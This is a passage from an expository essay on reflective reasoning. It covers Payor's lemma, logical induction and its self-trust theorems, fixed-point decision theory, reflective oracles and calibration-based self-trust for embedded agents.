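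A commenter extended Kumar's result to less reliable members. Suppose we know only that, when the condition is met, the credence that any given member cooperates is above 0.9. With three members, the lemma yields a credence above 0.7 that all of them cooperate. Demski pointed out that this conclusion is looser. If PA proves that a group cooperates, anyone who trusts PA should expect it to cooperate, but a proof that some agent's credence in cooperation is above 0.7 is a reason to expect cooperation only if that agent's credences are reliable.

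None of this produces a working program, because the 2013 functions are not computable and the typefree axioms require certainty of every truth of arithmetic. But *Comparing Payor & Löb* gives a reason to keep looking, which is that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. It can depend on whether a player reasons in PA or in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and this difference should hardly matter to someone confident that both are sound. Demski also notes that trust and belief can differ under uncertainty. Someone can think her credence in rain is very probably accurate and still think rain is unlikely.

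Demski's words for the boxes are open to dispute. A commenter on the comparison would call □φ → φ "hope" instead of reliability, because it describes a willingness to bring φ about once one believes it. If φ is a disaster, this willingness is harmful fatalism. On this reading, a group that meets the assumption of Payor's lemma is like people signing a contract that binds each to pay for a project only if enough others sign. Signing is easier than agreeing to pay unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded.

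Critch's strategy also works only in a game where everyone already knows what counts as cooperating. Löb's theorem supports a more general method, in which an agent looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, then that follows" and takes the action with the best provable consequence. Demski tried to construct a counterpart based on Payor's lemma. When the counterpart uses proofs, it is closely related to the Löbian method, but only because trust and belief are equivalent in that case. He did not know what the procedure should be for credences, or whether he was pursuing the right analogy.

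## Logical induction: a computable reasoner that learns to trust its later beliefs

The credence functions of 2013 describe a reasoner that has finished thinking, and no program can compute them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program, called a logical inductor, that writes down a finite list of credences every day and keeps revising them as it runs for longer and as new proofs arrive. Its credences on any given day may break the laws of probability, but in the long run it learns what its own credences are, gives sensible answers to credence liars and trusts its later credences.

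### Credences as prices

Logical induction can be pictured as a market with a share for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.7 in φ means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares in φ at 70 cents. Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n. A theorem prover runs in the background. In the standard example, by day n it has listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

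Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person's credences should never guarantee a bookmaker a profit. This demand is too strict for sentences of arithmetic, because a bookmaker can profit by knowing a theorem that the other person has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it by limiting the bookmakers' computing power and by letting them win some money, as long as their total winnings stay bounded.

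"Logical Induction" calls these bookmakers traders. A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of all prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader can't buy a whole share at every price below 80 cents and none at 80 cents or above. It must reduce its order gradually as the price rises. One simple trader buys whichever of φ and not-not-φ is cheaper and sells the other. It profits from any lasting difference in price without using the meaning of φ.

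The prover never settles some sentences, so the value of a trader's shares may never be determined. The definition therefore covers every world still open on day n, meaning every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. Suppose the prover has listed "φ or ψ" but will never list either φ or ψ by itself. A trader has bought ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. In every open world at least ten of these shares pay $1 each, so together they are worth at least $10.

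A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds open on those days, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market. A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail this criterion. A trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents each time until the prover listed the sentence and gaining 50 cents a day from then on.

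### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm that meets the criterion starts by listing all traders. It goes through every pair of a program and a time limit, and runs the program within that limit. If the program doesn't output a valid strategy, the algorithm counts the result as "no trade".

The algorithm then merges the traders on the list into a single one. The merged trader includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget of b dollars, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget in some open world. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the others.

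Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader has nothing to gain. Consider an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the merged trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the merged trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. On day n, the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some close enough to these that the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Its gains over all days then add up to at most $1, so the merged trader does not exploit the market, and therefore no single trader does.

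A commenter on Yuan's post points out that the merged trader is computable but not efficiently computable. The algorithm has to prevent every trader on its list from exploiting its prices, so it needs far more time than any of them.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

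Prices can also be right long before the prover finds the proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write down sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and PA proves all of them, but the proofs are very long. The price of φₙ on day n then approaches $1 as n grows, even if the prover will not reach φₙ for another billion days. Otherwise a trader could buy φₙ whenever it was too cheap, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

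Where there is no such pattern, prices approach the frequency with which statements of that kind are true. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents. Coherence would instead require a price of either $0 or $1, because the digit can be computed.

### Knowing today's prices

A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can describe it. The reasoner needs no extra symbol for its credences, because "Pₙ(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.7" is already a sentence about a finite computation, and PA either proves or refutes it.

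The introspection theorem concerns an efficiently written list of sentences φₙ and, for each day, an interval from aₙ to bₙ. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

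Suppose the interval is 0.6 to 0.7, the margin is 0.001, and the day is late enough for εₙ to be tiny. If the reasoner's credence in φₙ is 0.62, it is nearly certain that this credence is in the interval. If the credence is 0.58, it is nearly certain that it is not. If the credence is 0.6004, which is within the margin of 0.6, the theorem gives no guarantee. Approximate reflection made the 2013 reasoner completely certain of its credences to within every margin at once, whereas a logical inductor has a positive margin and some doubt on every day. We can choose how fast the margin shrinks, but the theorem doesn't give a rate for the doubt.

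The theorem holds because traders can see today's prices when they place their orders. Suppose φₙ costs 62 cents, and a share in "φₙ costs between 60 and 70 cents today" costs only 90 cents. A trader can buy that share and wait for the prover to confirm the computation. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market. The theorem needs a margin because the trader has to shrink its order gradually as the price of φₙ approaches 60 or 70 cents.

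### A brain scanner and an 80% threshold

Suppose a friend has a very precise brain scanner that can read your credences. She asks for your credence in this claim: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your credence rises above 80% and makes it false. If you become confident that it is false, your credence falls below 80% and makes it true.

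For a logical inductor, the diagonal lemma supplies one such sentence for every day, with

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8 as n grows. If the price kept straying from 80 cents by some fixed amount, a trader could profit from it:

| Price of χₙ on day n | Is χₙ true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | Yes | Buy, and collect $1 later | 30 cents |
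| 90 cents | No | Sell, and owe nothing later | 90 cents |
| Extremely close to 80 cents | Depends on which side it is on | None that a trader can rely on | – |

The last row depends on each trader's orders changing continuously with the price. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell whenever it was 80 cents or more, no price would stop it from trading. A trader whose orders must change gradually buys at some prices, sells at others, and does neither at some price in between. The algorithm finds such a price, close enough to 80 cents that no trader can exploit the difference.

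A credence of 0.8 is also a fair estimate of how often these sentences are true. The fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80%, although the theorem does not guarantee that it stays there. The price is therefore slightly below 80 cents on some days, which makes χₙ true, and at or above 80 cents on others, which makes it false.

The 2013 reasoner had to give W, its liar at 0.3, a permanent credence of 0.3, although W was false. A logical inductor is only temporarily unsure of χₙ. Computing Pₙ(χₙ) after day n settles whether χₙ is true, and the price of χₙ on later days goes to 0 or 1. This later correction also helps with λ, "I am not certain of this sentence", which left the 2013 reasoner certain of a falsehood. The daily version is "my credence in this sentence on day n is below 1". Its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, by the same argument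 as before, since any lower price would make the sentence true and underpriced. If the price is exactly $1 on some day, that day's sentence is false, but the reasoner eventually finds this out.

### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor's current credence in φₙ is close to the probability-weighted average of the credences it might have later. If it gives equal probability to having a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 next month, its credence today is about 0.6.

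Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a reasoner's present credence can equal its expected later credence even if it thinks its later self will be wrong about everything. Suppose the reasoner has credence 0.5 in φ and is sure that its later credence will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is then 0.5, the same as its present one.

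Self-trust should instead mean roughly that, conditional on my later credence in φ being above p, my present credence in φ is at least p. This is the soundness schema with high confidence in place of proof. But a good reasoner should not satisfy this condition exactly as stated. Let χ be equivalent to "my later credence in χ will be below 0.8". If that later credence will be above 0.8, then χ is false, so the reasoner's present credence in χ, conditional on this, should be 0, not at least 0.8. The reasoner can do better than its later self here because it supposes an exact fact about its later credence, which its later self cannot determine so exactly.

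The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the condition. Let w be 0 if the later credence is p or less and 1 if it is at least p + δ, and let w rise in a straight line between these points. Write E for the reasoner's expectation on day n, and let the truth value of φₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The later day can be any day after n that is not too hard to work out from n. Then

E(w × truth value of φₙ) ≥ p × E(w),

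up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

To see what this means, let p be 0.9 and δ be 0.02, and suppose that today the reasoner expects one of three later credences in φₙ:

| Later credence in φₙ | Probability today | Weight w | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

E(w) is 0.30, so the right-hand side is 0.27, and the theorem requires the left-hand side to be at least about 0.27. So in the cases where the reasoner expects to become confident of φₙ, weighted by w, it already thinks φₙ is true at least 90% of the time. It can trust its later self in this way and still doubt φₙ today, with a present credence of about 0.36, the average of the three later ones.

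The perverse reasoner fails this test. It expects, with probability 1/2, to be certain of φ when φ is false, and never expects to be confident of φ when φ is true, so the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.45. A logical inductor passes the test for the liar χ, because it expects its later credence in χ to be extremely close to 0.8. If p is 0.8, w is almost 0 and so are both sides. If p is 0.7 and δ is small, w is 1 whichever side of 0.8 the credence falls on, and the inductor thinks χ is about 80% likely, which is more than the required 70%.

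### What it believes about consistency

PA cannot prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because that would amount to proving its own consistency. For a logical inductor, trusting its later credence in 0 = 1 only means giving almost no credence to the claim that this credence will be above 0.9 on day m. Running the program up to day m would settle that claim, whereas no finite search can confirm that PA is consistent.

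The same difference shows in what a logical inductor over PA believes about PA itself. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the reasoner's credence on day n in the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. PA proves each of these sentences by exhaustive checking. A program can also write them down quickly, because it only needs to include the definition of f(n), not calculate its value. They are therefore a list of theorems like φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ above, and the reasoner comes to believe them long before anyone could carry out the checks.

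A logical inductor learns to believe the same about stronger theories, such as ZFC, if they are consistent. A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do as well on consistent theories, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent ones. If a program can efficiently list theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for the prover to have found by then.

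A logical inductor's credence in the general statement "PA is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader with $1 bets on "PA is inconsistent". It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price fell to zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Because PA never proves its own consistency, on every day there is an open world in which all these shares pay. The trader's possible net worth would therefore be unbounded, and it would exploit the market. To prevent this, the credence in PA's inconsistency must stay above some positive number. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the credence below 1, because PA is sound and so does not prove its own inconsistency.

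These worlds are the ones with "infinite" numbers. The trader will never collect any money in the real world, but the definition of exploitation counts the other worlds equally. The theorem doesn't guarantee a high credence in PA's consistency. Different logical inductors can converge to different values, some of them far too low for a mathematician who is confident that PA is consistent.

The reasoner also becomes certain of each statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction with k or fewer symbols" without becoming certain that this holds for every k. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty in a general statement as it sees more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose credences become coherent in the limit can always do this, so the limitation isn't specific to their criterion.

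Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can condition a logical inductor over PA on the sentence "PA is consistent". The result is a logical inductor over the theory that adds this sentence to PA as an axiom. The new reasoner is certain that PA is consistent, but its credence in the consistency of the enlarged theory again stays strictly between 0 and 1. The same happens at each further step of Turing's progression, where each new theory adds the consistency of the previous one as an axiom.

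In the limit, a logical inductor is certain only of what PA proves, because the two-trader argument applies to every sentence PA leaves open. Its limiting credences therefore cannot satisfy approximate reflection. If they did, the reasoner would be certain of arbitrarily narrow intervals around each limiting credence, so PA would prove that the credence lies in those intervals. A program could then compute the limiting credences by searching through PA's proofs, but no program can compute a coherent credence function. So a logical inductor learns what its credences are on each day, but it does not in general learn their limits.

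### No deadline and no single question

All these theorems are about the long run. Someone could set every credence of a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion allows unreasonable credences on any finite number of days, so it doesn't guarantee that the credences on any particular day are reasonable.

No program can give a general deadline either. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day after which φ's price would stay within that margin of $1 if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while also looking for a margin that the price violates after the announced day. If φ had no proof, its price would settle below $1 and we would eventually find such a margin, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves. Mercier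 and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable functions therefore applies here too, since the reasoner cannot in general know how close it is to its final answer.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one set of prices, it calculates the merged trader's gain under every assignment of truth values to the sentences being traded. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰ assignments, and the algorithm may have to test many sets of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use, and they compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which is uncomputable but has guided the design of methods that computers can run.

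The guarantees also cover only lists of questions, not single ones. The reasoner learns that its beliefs about φₙ are reliable because traders would have endless chances to profit from the list if they were not. A single mistaken belief is not enough for a trader to exploit the market. An agent deciding whether to approve a particular successor faces a single question, so the self-trust theorem does not establish whether its belief about that successor is reliable. There is also no way to direct the algorithm to spend more computation on one important question.

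In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked how this theory could help explain a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture. That confidence often rests on an analogy with something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor learns from any analogy that an efficient program can write down as two lists of sentences whose truth values usually match. Mike Shulman, another commenter, found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form.

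Later work uses similar ideas for agents that have to predict each other. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor to judge whether the program will cooperate before finding a proof either way. FairBot could then use that judgment when its proof search fails, but the guarantee would again apply to a long list of opponents, not to the first one it meets. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that there is a consistent way to predict worlds that contain agents using the same predictor. The theorem covers predictions of observations, not credences in arithmetic, and it relies on an oracle that gives those worlds access to the predictor's predictions.

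## What a reasoner inside its own world needs

A logical inductor's prices have no effect on most of the sentences it prices. But when an agent acts on its credences, its beliefs affect the world. Such an agent is an embedded reasoner, meaning that its beliefs and acts are part of the world it reasons about. The example of Alice's insecure boss showed how a credence can make the claim it is about false. When a credence can instead make the claim true, the evidence may not determine what to believe.

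### Beliefs that make themselves true

Hilary Greaves, who also invented the promotion case, gives an example of this kind. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence helps him, because his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore accurate once he adopts it. Neither the evidence nor the laws of probability give him a reason to prefer one of them, but Bob would much rather be certain that he will succeed than certain that he will fall.

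Standard Bayesian theory gives every agent a prior credence function to start from, so Bob's life would depend on which prior he happened to have. Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and others have worked on an alternative known as FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. A FixDT agent starts with a map instead of a prior. For each credence function the agent might adopt, the map gives the credences that the agent thinks would be right if it adopted that function. The agent then follows two rules:

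- Adopt only a fixed point of the map, meaning a credence function that the map returns unchanged.
- Among the fixed points, adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

Bob's map returns x for every x, so he can pick 1. If an agent's beliefs have no effect on the world, its map returns the same credences whatever it believes, and those credences are its only fixed point. Alice's map returns 1 for credences below 1/2 and 0 for all others, so it has no fixed point. FixDT excludes such maps by requiring continuity, and Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. Alice has to represent the sudden drop at 1/2 as a very steep slope, and her credence ends up on that slope, close to 1/2.

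FixDT might also not need a separate theory of action. Suppose an engineer connects a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor will run, so that a high credence starts the motor and a low one stops it. The robot can then start the motor by becoming confident that it will run. On this view, an action is any event that the agent's credences control, so the agent doesn't need to be given a list of its actions in advance.

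### Learning what one controls

Without such a list, the agent has to find out what it controls. This is difficult because it sees only what happens after it settles on a credence, not what would have happened if it had settled on a different one.

Suppose Bob is 99% sure that his chance of getting across equals his credence. He gives the other 1% to a gloomier hypothesis, on which his chance is only half his credence. If he adopts credence x, he should expect a chance of

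0.99x + 0.01 × x/2 = 0.995x.

This equals x only when x is 0, so the only credence Bob can consistently adopt is certainty that he will fall. A 1% doubt is enough to remove every good option. If he jumps at credence 0, he falls, as both hypotheses imply. He therefore learns nothing from the fall, and no amount of practice at that credence, even over a safety net, would remove the doubt.

Learning is easier where the frequency of an event is more extreme than the agent's credence in it. Suppose the motor runs 97% of the time when the robot's credence is 0.9, and 3% of the time when it is 0.1. At 0.9, the motor runs more often than the robot expected, so hypotheses that assigned a higher probability gain weight and the credence moves towards 1. The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby credences. A third fixed point, at 0.5, repels them because any small deviation from it grows. An agent can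 learn about fixed points that attract, but not in general about those that repel.

The good fixed point may repel, meaning that forecasts near it move further away as they are corrected. Suppose a news network forecasts the number of bank runs each week, and its forecasts frighten depositors enough to cause 5% more runs than it forecast. A forecast of zero would be accurate. But if the network forecasts 100 runs, there are 105, and if it honestly corrects its forecast each week, the number keeps rising. The network could reverse the trend by reporting 10% fewer runs than it expects. But its reports would then no longer state what it expects, and viewers who noticed could correct for the reduction.

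One response is that every learner leaves some possibilities untested. Perhaps an obscure ritual would bring about utopia, and nobody will ever find out. Bob's situation seems worse, because a person can try a ritual without believing in it, while Bob would have to hold a belief he considers false before he could test a higher credence.

### Ten dollars or five

The credence functions of 2013 have a similar problem with ordinary choices. Recall the agent from the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that takes option B, a sure $5, over option A, which pays $10 unless the liar R ("my credence in R is below 0.1") is true. The commenter listed credences that lead to this choice and seem to satisfy approximate reflection:

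| Statement | Credence |
|---|---|
| R | 0.1 |
| I choose A | 0 |
| I choose B | 1 |
| My credence in "I choose A" is below 0.001 (or any other positive number) | 1 |
| My credence in "R, and I choose A" is more than half my credence in "I choose A" | 1 |

In the last row, the agent is certain that R is more likely than not if it chooses A, so A looks worse to it than B.

The credence in R on the supposition "I choose A" is the credence in "R, and I choose A" divided by the credence in "I choose A". Both the numerator and the denominator are 0, so approximate reflection makes the agent certain that each is smaller than every positive fraction. But it doesn't constrain their ratio, which could be any number from 0 to 1. For example, the agent may be certain that the two credences are 6η and 10η, where η is an infinitesimal. The ratio is then 0.6, and A seems to be worth $4.

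The only fault is in a credence conditional on an act that the agent is sure it will not perform. The agent's credence in R itself is fine. R does not depend on the choice, so A is worth $9 by the agent's own unconditional credences. It is actually worth $10, because R, like W, is false. Another commenter had run into similar problems with payoffs that did not involve a credence liar.

Agents that act on proofs can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the sentence S: "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If S has a proof, the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true. The agent can carry out this reasoning in its theory, so the theory proves □S → S and, by Löb's theorem, S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 without having proved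 anything false.

One of several possible remedies is for the agent to choose any option to which it gives credence exactly 0. It can then never be certain that its credence in choosing A is exactly 0, so it never divides by zero. But this credence can still be infinitesimal, as in the example, and then the ratio is as arbitrary as before.

Random choice works better. If the agent tosses coins to give each option at least a 1% chance of being chosen, its credence that it will choose A is at least 0.01. Approximate reflection then fixes the ratio to within any margin. As long as the agent regards the coins as independent of R, the ratio is 0.1, and the agent sees that A is worth $9. However, the agent will sometimes choose an option it considers a mistake.

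A commenter in the 2013 discussion suggested that the agent not condition on the act at all. The agent would use a function that gives each act's payoff, and calculate the expected payoffs from its unconditional credences. For A, this gives 0.9 × $10 = $9. The commenter added that several such agents playing a game against each other would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

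### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, took the same approach with programs in place of sentences. They started with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the players are programs with access to each other's code, each could try to predict the other by running it, but then both would run forever. A device that determines whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that also use it.

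A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs, including programs that call the oracle themselves. Given a program M and a rational number p, it answers whether the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p. The answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly p, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle needs this freedom because a program can query it about the program's own output. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.3, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never return 1, so the right answer would be no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always return 1, so the right answer would be yes. The oracle therefore has to answer yes with probability 0.7. The program then returns 1 with probability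 exactly 0.3, and at that value the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

The 2013 reasoner divided its confidence about W, the liar at 0.3, in the same proportions, although only W or its negation could be true. With the oracle, the percentages are how often something actually happens, so no one has to be wrong. The proof that the oracle exists again uses Kakutani's theorem.

An agent with two options needs only one question. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and write u₁ and u₀ for the payoffs of the two options. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

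(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

If the payoffs are uncertain, E simulates the world to get them. E's overall probability of returning 1 is above 1/2 exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, and chooses option 1 if the answer is yes.

This gives the right result for the choice between $10 and $5. Suppose B pays $5, and A pays $10 unless a liar program with threshold 0.1 returns 1, which it does one time in ten. With $10 as the unit, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.5, so E returns 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers yes, and the agent chooses A. The agent never has to suppose that it chooses A, because E simulates the world with "A" in place of the agent's output.

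The simulated world may contain other agents that are just as powerful. Each asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer, so the simulation always finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. Each is indifferent between heads and tails, so its question falls exactly at the threshold, where the oracle answers at random.

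This method assumes that the agent already has a model of the world with a slot for its own act, and the oracle does not help the agent find that slot. It also matters what goes in the slot. Two copies of such an agent defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each holds the other's choice fixed while varying its own.

### How far such oracles can be computed

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any given question. Then a program M could calculate this probability for the question "is the probability that M returns 1 greater than 1/2?" and return 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If M returns 0, the oracle must always answer no, so the result was at most 0.1 and M would have returned 1. If M returns 1, the oracle must always answer yes, so the result was at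 least 0.9 and M would have returned 0.

Suitable answers can be computed for a finite list of questions if the programs they concern ask the oracle only questions on the list, and only a limited number each. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a list into a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. For example, three questions about programs that use the oracle at most twice produce a game with 15 players, each with two options, which known algorithms can solve.

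Some, but not all, reflective oracles for the full set of questions are computable in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the computable-in-the-limit kind to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A Bayesian player who repeatedly meets the same opponents learns to predict them if her prior gives some weight, a "grain of truth", to the strategies they actually use. But each player's best strategy depends on what that player expects the others to do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

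The strategies that programs with a shared reflective oracle can play form such a class. Bayesian players with beliefs about this class come close to a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and play it repeatedly. If they do not know the game, they need to experiment more than a Bayesian would. Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. These players also converge to an approximate equilibrium, even though they do not know at the start that they have opponents.

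The weak point is the assumption that all players share one oracle, which selects the same answer for everyone when several are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that predicts itself, since its beliefs about itself and about the world can come from one source. They construct such an agent, which predicts how it will act later and chooses the best action now given that prediction, without planning ahead.

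*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes self-prediction further, with agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. Each agent treats its possible actions as evidence about the world and chooses the one that leads it to expect the best outcome. Its prior gives more weight to worlds with short descriptions, and a world that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated agents. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do, and two copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

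These agents have to condition on acts they may never perform. Their prior includes every computable world, so no act gets a credence of exactly 0 and conditioning never requires dividing by zero. But the resulting conditional credence can still be wrong. Bayesian learning corrects predictions about what actually happens, so a false belief about an untaken act can survive indefinitely. The equilibrium that these agents provably approach is therefore "subjective", meaning that each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs.

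### Trust from a track record

A reasoner could judge its own credences as we judge a thermometer, by their past accuracy rather than by a proof that they are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* illustrates the idea with Christensen's case of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she has not slept for 36 hours. She still has all her evidence about the patient, but she now has reason to doubt her judgment of it.

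Such doubts are surprisingly hard for a coherent reasoner who knows its own credences. Suppose the doctor knows that her credence in her diagnosis is above 99%. She cannot also give a 5% probability to being more than 99% confident and wrong, because her credence in the diagnosis would then be at most 95%.

Sherrilyn Roush's solution separates a reasoner's credence in a claim from the objective probability that the claim is true, given that credence. A calibration curve shows this probability for each level of credence. If a witness is 95% sure that she has identified the right man, but the curve for witnesses like her gives 70% at that credence, her credence should drop to 70%. The argument for this rule rests only on the laws of probability and the principle that credences should match known objective probabilities. The witness's original evidence still counts, because it determines which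 point on the curve applies to her. A simpler rule based only on her overall success rate would not account for how strong her evidence was in this case.

Roush's rule works when the correction does not change the facts. Suppose Alice is sure to be promoted if her credence that she will be is 0.3 or 0, and sure not to be if it is 1. Starting from 0.3, the rule raises her credence to 1, lowers it to 0, raises it to 1 again, and so on. For an embedded reasoner, the calibration curve plays the role of the map in FixDT. The reasoner needs a fixed point of the curve, which one correction may not reach.

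A track record is also worthless if the reasoner grades its own predictions. If a doctor counts a diagnosis as correct whenever he feels sure of it, his record can look excellent even if he is often wrong. The outcomes have to come from outside the reasoner's own judgment, as a logical inductor's come from its theorem prover.

With such outcomes, good calibration can sometimes be proved. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that forecasts an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time. It gives some weight to every program that can use the oracle, and more to shorter ones. Unlike Solomonoff's original method, which weighs ordinary programs in the same way, Kusum's predictor is itself one of the programs it weighs, so its hypotheses can refer to its own forecasts.

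Suppose a 1 follows 80% of the time when the predictor gives it a probability of about 0.7. One of the predictor's hypotheses makes the same forecasts as the predictor, but slightly higher near 0.7, so it would fit the data better by an ever-growing factor. That cannot happen, because the predictor gave this hypothesis a fixed share of weight at the start and so can fall behind it by at most a fixed factor. The average error therefore shrinks to zero in any range of forecasts that keeps recurring, whatever the sequence is. (Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less, just as a trader's orders shrink gradually.) For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues proved in general only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. It stays there if the outcomes become known soon enough, as they do in Kusum's setting, where each outcome arrives before the next forecast.

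The predictor also learns rules that cover only part of the sequence. Suppose every second digit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no pattern. Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn this. Kusum proves that the reflective version succeeds and limits how many large errors it makes. If the length of the rule's description plus a constant that depends on the predictor is 1,000 bits, at most about 35,000 of the predictor's forecasts of the repeated digits are wrong by more than 0.1. Logical induction has no comparable bound, but its algorithm can in principle run on an ordinary computer.

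A track record is a limited substitute for proof for the agent that wants to approve a successor. It can show that errors are uncommon, but disasters have to be extremely rare to be tolerable over a long series of self-modifications. To be 95% confident that the risk per modification is below one in a million, the agent would need about three million modifications without a disaster. The record is also useful only if future modifications resemble past ones, and a much cleverer successor may do things that none of its predecessors did.

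### Four requirements

An embedded reasoner has to be computable, since it runs on something in the world. It needs a model of itself, because its own beliefs and acts are among the facts it reasons about. To plan, or to leave decisions to a successor, it has to trust the beliefs that it or the successor will hold later. To choose well, it needs sound beliefs about acts it will not perform.

| Requirement | Results that meet it | What is missing |
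|---|---|---|
| Computability | Logical induction | Speed, and any deadline for good credences |
| A self-model | Approximate reflection; reflective oracles; logical induction | The first two are at best computable in the limit; the third has a margin of error and some doubt on every day |
| Trust in later beliefs | The self-trust theorem for logical inductors; Kusum's calibration theorem, for forecasts | Guarantees for a single important question |
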